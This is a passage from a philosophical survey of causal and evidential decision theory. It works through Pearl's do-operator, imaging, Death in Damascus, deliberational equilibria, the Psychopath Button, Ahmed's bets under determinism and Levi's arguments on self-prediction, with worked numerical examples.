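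Arrows run from disposition to prediction and act, and from both of those to payoff. The equations reproduce the credences of the four-world model, so the agent's credence in the million, conditional on taking one box, is still 0.9.

To evaluate an option, we delete the equation for the act and set the act by hand. In the graph, this cuts the arrow from disposition to act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this method, writes the operation as do(A). Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, describes it as minor surgery on the model and identifies it with Lewis's little miracle. The other equations still hold, so the disposition and the prediction keep their original credences:

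U(one-box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

The model also connects dependency hypotheses with imaging. Once we fix the background variables, the equations determine what the agent would get under each option.

| Disposition | In character? | Actual world | Credence | Payoff under do(one box) | Payoff under do(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
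| One box | Yes | w1 | 0.45 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | No | w3 | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both | No | w2 | 0.05 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both | Yes | w4 | 0.45 | $0 | $1,000 |

Each option's payoff is the same in the first two settings, and likewise in the last two. Grouping the settings by their payoffs gives Lewis's two cells, each with a credence of 0.5.

We get an imaging function from the same table by taking one row at a time. In the first row, w1, the agent takes one box. If we set the act to two-boxing and leave the disposition alone, the result is w3, so all of w1's credence moves there. In the second row, the agent already takes both boxes, so the same operation changes nothing. Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable as it was. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, calls this property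 consistency, and philosophers know it as strong centring.

Sjölander treats each setting of the error terms as a different agent and the probabilities as describing a population of agents. Causal decision theory then maximises the average utility that would result if every agent performed the act. Since agents with different settings may respond differently, Sjölander proposes that an agent should instead maximise a model of its *own* counterfactual utility, and shows that this is optimal under certain assumptions about how to measure performance. Lewis's theory seems close to this already, because its weights are the agent's credences about its own situation.

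In a structural-equation model, each setting of the background variables determines what would happen under every act. This assumes the counterfactual determinacy that Lewis rejected, so a model of the coin bet would need a background variable for how an untossed coin would have landed. Pearl's adjustment formula avoids this assumption because it requires only the graph and the agent's credences.

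### The adjustment formula

Pearl shows that do(A) moves credence as an imaging function does, given two conditions. First, worlds that agree on everything the act doesn't affect must count as equally near. Second, a world's credence must go to the nearest worlds where A is true, in proportion to the credence those worlds already have. This second condition is Joyce's revised rule.

Suppose Stalnaker's smoker is now sure that the genetic explanation is true. On the earlier figures, his credence that he has the tendency is 0.5. If he has it, his risk of cancer is 22% and he is 90% likely to smoke. His credence that he has the tendency, smokes and gets cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.099, and this stays where it is when he supposes that he smokes. His credence of 0.05 that he has the tendency but doesn't smoke must move to worlds where he has the tendency and smokes. Of this, 22%,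 or 0.011, goes to worlds where he gets cancer, bringing their total to 0.11. The same steps for the case where he lacks the tendency give 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01. His risk of cancer if he smoked is therefore 12%, and the calculation for not smoking also gives 12%. Conditional credence would have given 20% for smoking and 4% for not smoking.

Let z stand for everything the act doesn't affect and y for everything it might. The world where the agent does A and both z and y hold keeps its own credence and receives its share from the worlds where z holds but the agent doesn't do A:

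C(A, y and z) + C(y | A and z) × C(not A, and z) = C(z) × C(y | A and z).

Adding up the results for every z gives the adjustment formula:

C(y | do(A)) = Σ C(z) × C(y | A and z), summing over the values of z.

If we multiply by the value of each world and sum over y as well, we get

U(A) = Σ C(z) × V(A and z).

This is Lewis's sum with z in place of K. It is especially close to Skyrms's version because z covers what lies outside the agent's influence. The agent often needs to adjust for only part of z. In Newcomb's problem, adjusting for the prediction alone is enough.

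Like Lewis's formula, the adjustment formula gives no answer if the agent is certain that it won't do A when z holds, but the structural equations still give one. If an agent disposed to one-box were certain that it never acts out of character, and therefore that the predictor is right, we could still set its act to two-boxing without changing its disposition, and calculate a payoff of $1,001,000.

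Pearl's derivation excludes feedback loops like the one in Bill's remote control. Fusco calls it an open question whether the treatments of imaging by Gärdenfors, Skyrms and Pearl are all equivalent, although Lewis argued that the causal theories of his day were equivalent. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) develops a framework that includes conditioning, Lewis's sharp imaging and Gärdenfors's general imaging as special cases. These three methods differ in which worlds receive a world's credence and how those worlds divide it, and a causal graph is one way of making that choice.

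### Acts that leave something open

The do-operator sets a variable to a particular value, but an agent may consider an act that leaves the value open. Pearl imagines visitors who, after a terrible meal, say they should have asked the taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of visitors to the restaurant with the terrible meal and 10% to each of the others. If these visitors had ruled it out, where would they have gone?

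Imaging with these figures alone gives each of the other restaurants a probability of 0.5. But suppose the third restaurant pays 10% of drivers to take everyone there. The other drivers never go to the third, and take 8/9 of their visitors to the first and 1/9 to the second. The overall figures are unchanged. But if the first restaurant were ruled out, the other drivers would take all their visitors to the second, so the second now has a probability of 0.9.

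Pearl concludes that imaging commits the agent to an assumption about how the driver would choose among the remaining options. Without such an assumption, the structural theory gives only a range for the quality of the meal, between what the visitors could expect at each of the two restaurants. A defender of imaging can reply that the answer should change when the visitors learn about the drivers. Joyce pointed out to Pearl that advocates of imaging may not be committed to an answer when they don't know enough to say which worlds are nearest.

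Even the most specific things an agent can do at will may leave details open, such as the angle of the dart-thrower's hand. The model then needs an account of what determines the angle if they throw.

### Which graph, and which intervention

The credences in Newcomb's problem also fit another graph, in which a variable for whether the being is right replaces disposition, and the prediction depends on this variable and on the act. This graph has an arrow from act to prediction, and the do-operator gives the news values, just as imaging did when the agent held fixed whether the prediction was correct. The agent's credences in the four worlds don't determine which graph it should use, so it has to decide whether its act influences the prediction.

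Leaving out a common cause also leads to mistakes. Sjölander assumes that the error terms are independent, and notes that this is reasonable only if the model includes the common causes of its variables. Leaving the genetic tendency out of the smoker's model would produce the purely evidential figures again, as merging the two genetic cells did in Lewis's formula.

Even with the right graph, it may be unclear whether an act counts as directly setting a variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) warns that using the do-operator for both a mathematical operation and actions in the world can hide this problem. An agent could come to take one box by deciding on the spot or by training itself beforehand to be a one-boxer. Training would change its disposition and therefore the prediction, whereas do(one box) leaves the prediction unchanged. Pearl (2019), in *On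 the Interpretation of do(x)*, defends the operator even for variables that nobody can directly manipulate, such as cholesterol level, because an ideal intervention on them provides information about the effects of actions people can take. That may be enough for a scientist, but an agent still has to know whether its own act resembles the ideal intervention.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), put the distinction between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings it about at the centre of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. Stern reconstructs their argument in *The Chances of Choices*. An intervention is a cause of the act that comes from outside the rest of the model and can set the act to any value. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives the example of people who take a treatment because experimenters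 pay them to, rather than because they care about their health. Under the causal Markov condition, a standard axiom of causal modelling, variables are correlated only if one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have conditioned on one of their common effects. An intervention to take one box should therefore be uncorrelated with the prediction, unless the agent has evidence about something further downstream.

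The agent can then use the evidential theorist's formula and still get the causal theorist's answer. Conditional on *intervening* to take one box, its credence in the million is 0.5, and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* similarly argues that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes Meek and Glymour, who hold that evidential and causal theorists share their principles of choice but disagree about whether deciding is a way of intervening.

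An agent facing Newcomb's predictor has little reason to think that it is intervening, because that would make its choice unpredictable, and the predictor has an outstanding record. Stern describes how two-boxers could reply that a genuine choice must be causally independent of everything else in the model, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if it were intervening, even if it is almost certain that it isn't. Evidential theorists can reject this conception of choice. It also seems odd to base a decision entirely on a possibility that the agent considers very unlikely. Gallow points out that causal theorists who use interventions, including Hitchcock, don't need the agent to believe that it is intervening, because they can stipulate counterfactuals that hold fixed everything except the choice and its effects.

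Stern argues that Meek and Glymour's argument has two gaps, even if choices are interventions. One appears when an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking and a genetic condition can both cause low birth weight, and underweight babies do better if the cause was smoking rather than the condition. Given the oracle's news, smoking is evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition, although smoking does nothing to prevent it. So conditioning on an intervention to smoke still picks up a correlation that isn't causal.

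The other gap is that the Markov condition is plausible for objective probabilities but not for an agent's credences. For example, tosses of a coin of unknown bias are independent in objective chance but not in credence. Stern argues that both gaps would close if every option had to have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. He doesn't claim to have settled whether this is true.

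### Does causation depend on the deliberator?

All these methods assume that there are causal facts for the agent to have beliefs about. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it would be rational to do A for the sake of B. They favour the second view, on which causal facts depend on the standpoint of someone deciding what to do.

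Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the case into a Newcomb problem. The envelope's contents are already settled, so not paying dominates, but the people who pay don't get bills.

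In 1954, Dummett called this connection "quasi-causation", because he thought real causes couldn't come after their effects. Ten years later, he was willing to call it backwards causation. If we adopt the later usage, causal decision theory recommends paying. Price and Liu use this to pose a dilemma for causal theorists. If they define causation independently of rational action, for example by requiring causes to come first, they have to explain why an agent should always care about causation in that sense. If they define causation by what it would be rational to do, they can't use it to settle disputes about what is rational. Price and Liu accept the second option. They think causal decision theory then either agrees completely with evidential decision theory or gives way to it where the two conflict, depending on how we use the word "cause".

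A causal theorist would reply that if the man had kept quiet, the envelope still wouldn't have contained a bill, and he would have been tuppence richer. Lewis's ranking supports this, since the nearest world where he keeps quiet has the same past. The man also has reason to care about this counterfactual, because it concerns how much money he would have had. But Dummett denied that ordinary counterfactual reasoning is reliable in such cases. A causal graph doesn't settle the dispute either, because the two sides disagree about whether to draw an arrow from the word to the envelope.

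Causal theorists can also point out that Dummett thought it was rational to say "Click!" only if the man had strong grounds for believing in the regularity and no other causal explanation for it. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition explains why predictions match acts, and in the smoker's case a gene explains the link with cancer, so Dummett's argument doesn't apply to those cases as it stands. It is much harder to dismiss when nobody can explain the predictor's success.

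## Agents with beliefs about what they will choose

In the calculations for Newcomb's problem, the agent thought it equally likely to take one box or both, and this credence stayed fixed while it compared the two acts. But an agent can notice which act it is leaning towards while it deliberates. If someone has predicted its choice, that leaning is evidence about the prediction, and so about what each act would achieve. In some problems, which act is better then changes whenever the agent changes its mind.

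### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper based the standard example on an old tale that Somerset Maugham retold in his play *Sheppey*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death at his door. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was always in Aleppo.

To turn this into a decision problem, suppose that Death works from an appointment book, which he filled in weeks ago using reliable predictions. The man dies if tomorrow he is in the city listed in the book, and lives otherwise. The man knows all this, and knows he can't change the entry. In Fusco's version, he starts in the desert between the two cities and can travel to either at no cost.

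Suppose Death's forecast is 90% accurate whichever city the man chooses. Survival is worth 10 to him and death is worth 0. Let p be his credence that he will go to Damascus.

| He goes to | The book names | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | Damascus | 0.9p | 0 |
| Damascus | Aleppo | 0.1p | 10 |
| Aleppo | Damascus | 0.1(1 − p) | 10 |
| Aleppo | Aleppo | 0.9(1 − p) | 0 |

Lewis's formula uses two cells, one for each city the book might name. The man's credence that it names Damascus is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. His credence that it names Aleppo is therefore 0.9 − 0.8p. Going to Damascus saves him only if the book names Aleppo, and the reverse holds for going to Aleppo, so

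U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p.

The more confident he is that he will go to one city, the better the other looks. If he thinks he will probably go to Aleppo, with p at 0.2, Damascus is worth 7.4 and Aleppo 2.6. If he changes his mind and p rises to 0.8, the values swap.

Imaging gives the same results because it holds the book fixed, which leaves his credence about it unchanged. Under both methods, the value of going to a city given what the book says doesn't depend on p. His expectations about what he will do affect only the weights on these values, because his credence about the book depends on those expectations.

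The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem, but there it doesn't change how the acts rank. If the agent's credence in one-boxing is q and the predictor is 90% reliable, one-boxing is worth $100,000 + $800,000q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every q. In Damascus, neither act dominates, and the ranking depends entirely on p. The problem doesn't arise in the evidential theory, because the news value of each city is 1 whatever p is, so the two cities rank equally.

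### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms proposed treating an agent's calculations during deliberation as evidence about what it will do. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain why this seems reasonable. An agent that regards itself as rational expects to take the act with the higher utility. When it finds that one act currently looks better, it should become more confident that it will take that act. This gives it new evidence about the prediction, so it has to recalculate the utilities.

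The agent needs a rule for changing its credences in its acts and a rule for adjusting everything else to match. The usual choice for the second is Jeffrey conditionalization, named after Richard Jeffrey, which keeps every credence conditional on an act the same:

new C(X) = Σ new C(A) × C(X | A), summing over the options A.

The agent can compare the utility of each act with the status quo, which is the average utility of its acts weighted by its current credences in them. It raises its credence in acts that are better than the status quo and lowers its credence in those that are worse. One simple version multiplies the credence in each act by the act's utility and divides by the status quo. This works as long as no utility is negative.

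Suppose the man starts with p at 0.2. The status quo is worth 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.56, so the new p is 0.2 × 7.4/3.56, or about 0.416. His credence that the book names Damascus rises from 0.26 to about 0.433, and he recalculates.

| Round | p | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 7.40 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 5.67 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 5.14 | 4.86 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 5.03 | 4.97 |

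The process approaches an equilibrium at p = 0.5, where both cities are worth 5 and the man has no reason to revise his credences further. Skyrms proved that, in problems like this one, any smooth process that raises the credence of the better act leads to the equilibrium from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. A process that moves in jumps can overshoot. For example, if the man became certain of whichever act looked better, he would alternate between the two cities forever.

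The equilibrium can differ from one half. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death always predicts correctly, the agent is already in Damascus and values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, then staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. The two options are worth the same when her credence in staying is 0.5005.

Causal theorists disagree about what the agent should do once it reaches equilibrium. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, suggests that decision theory determines only what credences the agent should have about its acts when it finishes deliberating, not which acts are rational. He admits that this is "odd, to say the least". Joyce holds that at equilibrium the agent has taken account of all the freely available evidence about what its acts would cause. Both acts then have the same utility, so it may choose either. Soares and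 Levinstein assume that the agent flips a mental coin whose bias matches its credences. Death can predict how the coin lands, so their agent dies in whichever city it chooses.

Arntzenius also shows that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the updating rule is continuous. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one set of credences unchanged. But there may be more than one equilibrium. Suppose a benefactor who never errs has left a gift in the city where she predicted the man would go, and the gift is worth 10 in Damascus and 15 in Aleppo. If p is his credence that he will go to Damascus, then going to Damascus has an expected value of 10p and going to Aleppo 15(1 − p). If p starts at 0.75, these values are 7.5 and 3.75, so p rises towards 1 as he deliberates. He goes to Damascus and gets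 10, though he would have gone to Aleppo and got 15 if p had started low enough.

Arntzenius treats the step-by-step process as a "crutch" for seeing that equilibria exist. He thinks an ideally rational agent would already be in the best one, so this man should go to Aleppo. Fusco, who uses these dynamics to answer a puzzle about the laws of nature, allows, but doesn't require, the agent to reason its way to the better equilibrium. Skyrms's own rules keep the agent near its starting point. On his view, two people with the same values and the same evidence about the benefactor could rationally go to different cities because they began with different expectations about what they would choose.

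The approach also connects decision theory with game theory when each player treats the other players' acts as unknown states of the world. If the players start with the same credences, see no correlation between their acts and know one another's updating rules, their deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. As Arntzenius says, these assumptions are strong.

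### The Psychopath Button

In a case from Andy Egan, pressing a button kills every psychopath. Arntzenius calls the agent Johnny and gives him numbers. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die. Not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but his credence that he is one is 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0 conditional on not pressing. At first,

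U(press) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9,

and he should press. But if he becomes sure that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9 and the utility of pressing falls to −89. If he becomes sure that he won't, it rises to 10.

Egan thought pressing the button was obviously irrational, and took the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's cases compelling and develops a rival theory that stays as close as possible to the causal one. Pressing is also irrational under evidential decision theory, since the news value of pressing is −89.

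Arntzenius objected that Johnny can foresee regretting whatever he decides, though he had no strong intuition about whether Johnny should press. He held that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, a principle he named after Édith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. He argued that evidential theorists violate it too. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem knows that, whether she finds the opaque box full or empty, she will think it would have been better to take both boxes.

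Deliberation brings Johnny to an equilibrium where pressing and not pressing are equally good. This happens when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, because −100 × 1/11 + 10 × 10/11 = 0. His credence that he will press is then 1/11 divided by 0.9, or about 10%. (Arntzenius prints slightly lower figures, at which pressing would still be better by 1 unit.)

On Joyce's view, Johnny should be fairly confident that he won't press, but he would not be irrational if he did, which is not quite the answer Egan wanted. Joyce puts little weight on the intuition that pressing is irrational, because psychologists have found many systematic errors in people's judgements about choices, and these errors often survive reflection. The example also involves mass killing, which most people would refuse to do for reasons unrelated to the probabilities.

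Joyce also rejects the principle about regret. Johnny's credence of 1/11 reflects all the evidence he has when he chooses, and he can choose rationally on that basis even though he knows he will regret it. Arntzenius would reply that we should trust a future self who has the same values and more information, just as we should take advice from a friend who knows more. Johnny does learn something new once he decides to press, namely what he decided, but he can't use that information to make the decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce and argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's approach relies on the wrong way of calculating expected utility.

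Another response requires a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Neither pressing nor refraining passes this test. Egan considered this requirement but gave it up because of an example from Anil Gupta. In the example, people who choose cigars would usually be better off with cigarettes, and vice versa. Both groups would be worst off if they abstained from smoking, but people who choose to abstain are best off abstaining. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable option, but someone wavering between cigars and cigarettes has good evidence that it would be the worst one.

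### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* adds a third option to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the man can let a fair coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the coin. Whichever city Death's book lists, the coin gives the man an even chance of survival. If the fee is 0.1 units, using the coin is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9.

Causal decision theory tells him not to pay. Exactly one city is safe, so the utilities of the two cities always add up to 10, whatever he believes about the book. At least one of them must be worth 5 or more, which beats 4.9. Deliberation doesn't change this, since both cities are worth 5 at equilibrium. By the same argument, he should refuse to pay even a thousandth of a unit.

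Ahmed thought this was absurd. Only 10% of people who refuse the coin and choose a city themselves survive, compared with 50% of those who pay. The evidential theorist pays because the expected value of paying is 4.9 and that of refusing is 1.

Joyce replies that the man would be paying for something he already has. Death is probably waiting in whichever city he ends up choosing, and the other city would probably save him, but until he decides, he doesn't know which is which. At equilibrium, he gives each city an even chance of being safe, which is all the coin offers.

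Joyce agrees that the man should sometimes pay for a coin. Suppose he will face a perfect predictor later and can pay now to let a coin choose his city instead. From his present standpoint, his later choice of city is a consequence of refusing the coin, and he can predict that this choice will kill him. So under causal decision theory, he should pay for the coin before he reaches the decision but refuse it once he is making the decision.

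This explains the theory's advice, but some discomfort remains. In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists could say that one-boxers got richer than two-boxers because they faced fuller boxes. They have no similar reply here, because everyone faces one safe city and one deadly one. They can say only that each person who refused the coin and died would have lived by going to the other city. That is true, but the theory gave those people no way to tell which city was safe. Soares and Levinstein argue from this case that causal theorists' dependency hypotheses leave something out. They use it to motivate functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output.

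### An option with no credence

Lewis's formula and imaging have given the same answers so far, but their answers differ if the man becomes certain that he will go to Damascus, so that p is 1. His credence that the book names Damascus is then 0.9.

Evaluating Aleppo with Lewis's formula now requires dividing by zero. V(Aleppo and K) is undefined for both cells, so Aleppo has no utility.

Imaging moves the 0.9 credence to the world where the man goes to Aleppo and the book names Damascus, and the remaining 0.1 to the world where he goes to Aleppo and the book names Aleppo. The utility of going to Aleppo is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 1 for Damascus. Imaging can thus assign a much higher utility to going to Aleppo even when he is certain he will go to Damascus.

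Popper functions, which treat conditional credence as basic rather than defining it as a ratio, can repair Lewis's formula, and they fully solve the problem in this case. If the agent regards it as possible that he goes to Aleppo and the book names Damascus, the value of that cell must be 10, because he survives in every such world. The cell where the book names Aleppo has value 0, so Lewis's formula also gives Aleppo a utility of 9.

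Popper functions are a less complete repair when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose an agent is certain that it will decline the $30 bet on a fair coin. A Popper function could give heads any probability conditional on accepting. To get the right answer, we have to require this probability to match the chance of heads if the agent accepted, which is the same information that Sobel's tendencies add to imaging. Popper functions don't help if an option is impossible in some cell, as in the Faulty Signal Problem.

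Lewis's own answer was that agents shouldn't be certain. If p is 0.999 instead of 1, his formula gives Aleppo a utility of 8.992 without any additions. Soares and Levinstein give a reason for avoiding certainty that is specific to unstable problems. If the man is sure he will go to Damascus, he can't be both rational and right about what he will do, because either he goes there, although Aleppo has the higher utility, or he goes to Aleppo and his certainty was mistaken.

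That reason doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where an agent that knows it follows causal decision theory could be certain that it will take both boxes, and be right. Lewis's general objection was that absolute certainty is a resolve never to change one's mind. But someone can be sure what they are about to do and still be willing to reconsider. It seems strange that they would have to doubt their decision slightly to explain why it was better than the alternative.

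Imaging can evaluate going to Aleppo when p is 1, but it can't restart deliberation. The rule that multiplies credences leaves a credence of zero at zero, however good the act looks. Another rule might raise it, but Jeffrey conditionalization would then require credences conditional on going to Aleppo, which are undefined on the ratio definition. The man would see that he should go to Aleppo but have no standard way of becoming less certain that he won't. Undefined credences are also a problem for evidential theorists, who, as Arntzenius observes, can be sure of avoiding regret only if credences conditional on the rejected act remain defined after they decide.

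### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

All of this assumes that an agent can have credences about which option it will choose while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that these credences play no useful role in deliberation. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a similar view against Rabinowicz. He distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility from the strong thesis that it should have no credences about which option it will choose.

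Levi's main argument is about betting. Suppose an agent can do a or b and strictly prefers a. Someone offers it a bet that pays 10 units if the agent does a and nothing if it does b. The agent now has four options, because it can accept or refuse the bet and do either act. If the bet costs 9.99, the best option is to accept it and do a, since the agent then gains 0.01 and also gets the act it prefers. This option is best at any price below 10, so the agent's fair betting rate on a is 1.

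If betting rates measure credences, the agent is certain that it will do a. By the weak thesis, b is no longer an option, because it isn't a serious possibility. The argument applies to every choice, so rational agents would only have options they were already going to find acceptable, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi concludes that we should reject the assumption that the agent has credences about its options and uses them to set its betting rates. He grants that it could have such credences without using them this way, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon".

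Rabinowicz replied that the price an agent would pay for the bet combined with doing a isn't the price it would pay for the bet alone. If it doubted that it would do a after accepting the bet, it might refuse the bet alone. Levi answered that the agent can't have this doubt, because if accepting the bet and doing a is an option, the agent must believe that it will do both if it chooses to. But Levi's answer seems to show only that betting rates are a poor measure of credence when the agent controls the outcome. The agent may pay a high price for the bet because it can make itself win, even if it didn't expect to do a before anyone offered the bet.

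Death in Damascus also suggests that self-predictions are useful. The man can't influence the book, so he can bet on its contents in the ordinary way. Let p be his credence that he will go to Damascus. If he regards 0.6 as a fair betting rate that the book names Damascus, then 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.6, so p must be 0.625. He can avoid this credence only by having no definite credence about what Death wrote weeks ago or by giving up his opinion about Death's accuracy. Joyce treats an agent's credences about its acts as evidence about what those acts would cause, and Alan Hájek has also defended self-prediction.

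If Levi's strong thesis is right, it undermines both of Lewis's methods in exactly the cases where causal and evidential theorists disagree. Both methods need an unconditional credence about the prediction, and in these cases that credence depends on what the agent expects to do. If the cells are uncorrelated with the options, the agent can have credences about the cells without any about its options, but then the causal and evidential theories agree. Levi accepts this result. He thinks Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and that agents should evaluate options using the probabilities of consequences conditional on each option. This gives the same numbers as the evidential formula without requiring credences in the options.

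The weak thesis is much less damaging. Rabinowicz states it as a ban on agents assigning their own options a credence of 0 or 1, which removes the gap that an agent's certainty about its choice leaves in Lewis's formula. Levi's version allows an option to have a credence of zero and still be a serious possibility, just as a fair coin could land heads on every toss in an infinite series even though the probability of this is zero. On Levi's version, Lewis's formula still needs Popper functions or something like them. If agents can be certain of what they will do, then of the two methods, only imaging can evaluate their other options without such an addition.

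The dispute also affects an argument Arntzenius uses to defend causal theorists against the charge that their theory leaves them poorer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose. The evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if she hears that she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if she hears that she will lose. She loses an average of 70 cents per bet. The causal theorist ignores the announcement, always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents per bet.

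In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the causal theorist has no credences about which bet he will make. Without that assumption, the announcement gives him information about the game. If he hears that he will lose, he will bet on the Yankees if and only if they will lose. His credence that they will lose must therefore equal his credence that he will bet on them. Betting on them is better only if that credence is below one third, and he faces another Death in Damascus. If he hears that he will win, the problem becomes self-reinforcing, and the Yankees are the better bet only if he is more than two thirds confident that he will choose them.

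## Agents whose choices are fixed by the past and the laws of nature

If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at a past time and the laws of nature together entail which option an agent takes, even if the agent is still unsure what it will do. The agent has no influence over the past or the laws, so a causal theorist would like it to hold both fixed while it considers each option. But it can't do this for an option it won't take, because that option contradicts the combination of the past and the laws. *Decision-making under determinism* traces the problem to logic, since an agent with any control over its act also controls some logical consequences of facts outside its control.

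In most decisions, it makes no practical difference whether the other choice would have required a misfiring neuron or a slightly different early universe. Someone choosing between tea and coffee can ignore the question. It matters when the agent's payoff depends on the laws of nature or on the exact state of the distant past.

### A bet on the distant past

Arif Ahmed devised a decision of this kind, which *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents as an offer from Billy to Suzie. Suzie must choose one of two bets on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

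| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes in determinism and trusts Billy. Whatever the world was like on that day, Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2. If her credence in P is c, and nothing she does now affects P, then

U(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10.

But Suzie is also certain that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. She therefore knows that everyone in her position who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. These are also the bets' news values. Causal decision theory seems to recommend a certain loss, and if she follows it, a bookmaker could repeat the offer and collect $1 from her every time.

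The case resembles Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where many causal theorists already accept that two-boxers do worse. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives two reasons for thinking that Suzie's case is harder for causal theorists. First, everyone who heard it preferred Bet 2, and the causal theorists among them insisted that their theory must agree. Second, causal theorists can dismiss an infallible predictor as science fiction, but determinism is harder to dismiss because many sensible people believe in it. The first reason is weak because it rests on an informal poll, but the second is good.

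A causal theorist might reply that if determinism is true, Suzie isn't free, so decision theory doesn't apply to her choice. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe growing pressure to give up either causal decision theory or the idea that agents who take determinism seriously face choices. *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues that a theory of choice should apply to the decisions people actually face, whatever physics implies about their freedom.

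It also offers a version without determinism. Suppose the laws make some past state Q 20% likely given Bet 1 and 80% likely given Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Bet 1 is $2 better in both cases, but its news value is −$0.20, compared with $0.20 for Bet 2. This version is less of a problem for causal theorists because it has the same structure as the case of the smoker with the gene, where they willingly ignore the correlation.

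### What Suzie can hold fixed

The four relevant worlds show how each of Lewis's methods handles the original bets. Suppose Suzie thinks she is equally likely to take either bet.

| World | Suzie takes | P | Do the actual laws hold? | Credence | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Bet 1 | false | yes | 0.5 | −$1 |
| s2 | Bet 2 | true | yes | 0.5 | $1 |
| s3 | Bet 1 | true | no | 0 | $10 |
| s4 | Bet 2 | false | no | 0 | −$10 |

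To evaluate Bet 1 by imaging, Suzie has to move the credence of s2 to a world where she takes Bet 1. No possible world matches s2 in both its laws and its past, so she must choose between s3, which has the same past, and s1, which has the same laws. If she always keeps the past, then

U(Bet 1) = 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $10 = $4.50

U(Bet 2) = 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$10) = −$4.50.

If she always holds the laws fixed, all her credence moves to s1 when she supposes that she takes Bet 1 and to s2 when she supposes that she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, the same as their news values.

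Suzie faces the same choice when she draws up the cells for Lewis's formula. A cell that specifies both the laws and the whole past entails which bet she takes, so it contains no worlds where she takes the other one. Pruss (2010), in *causal decision theory and determinism*, allows such cells and concludes that someone who is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate, because one of the two values she is trying to compare is undefined. Lewis would not have allowed them. As Gallow points out, Lewis wrote in a later postscript that he had presupposed that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis.

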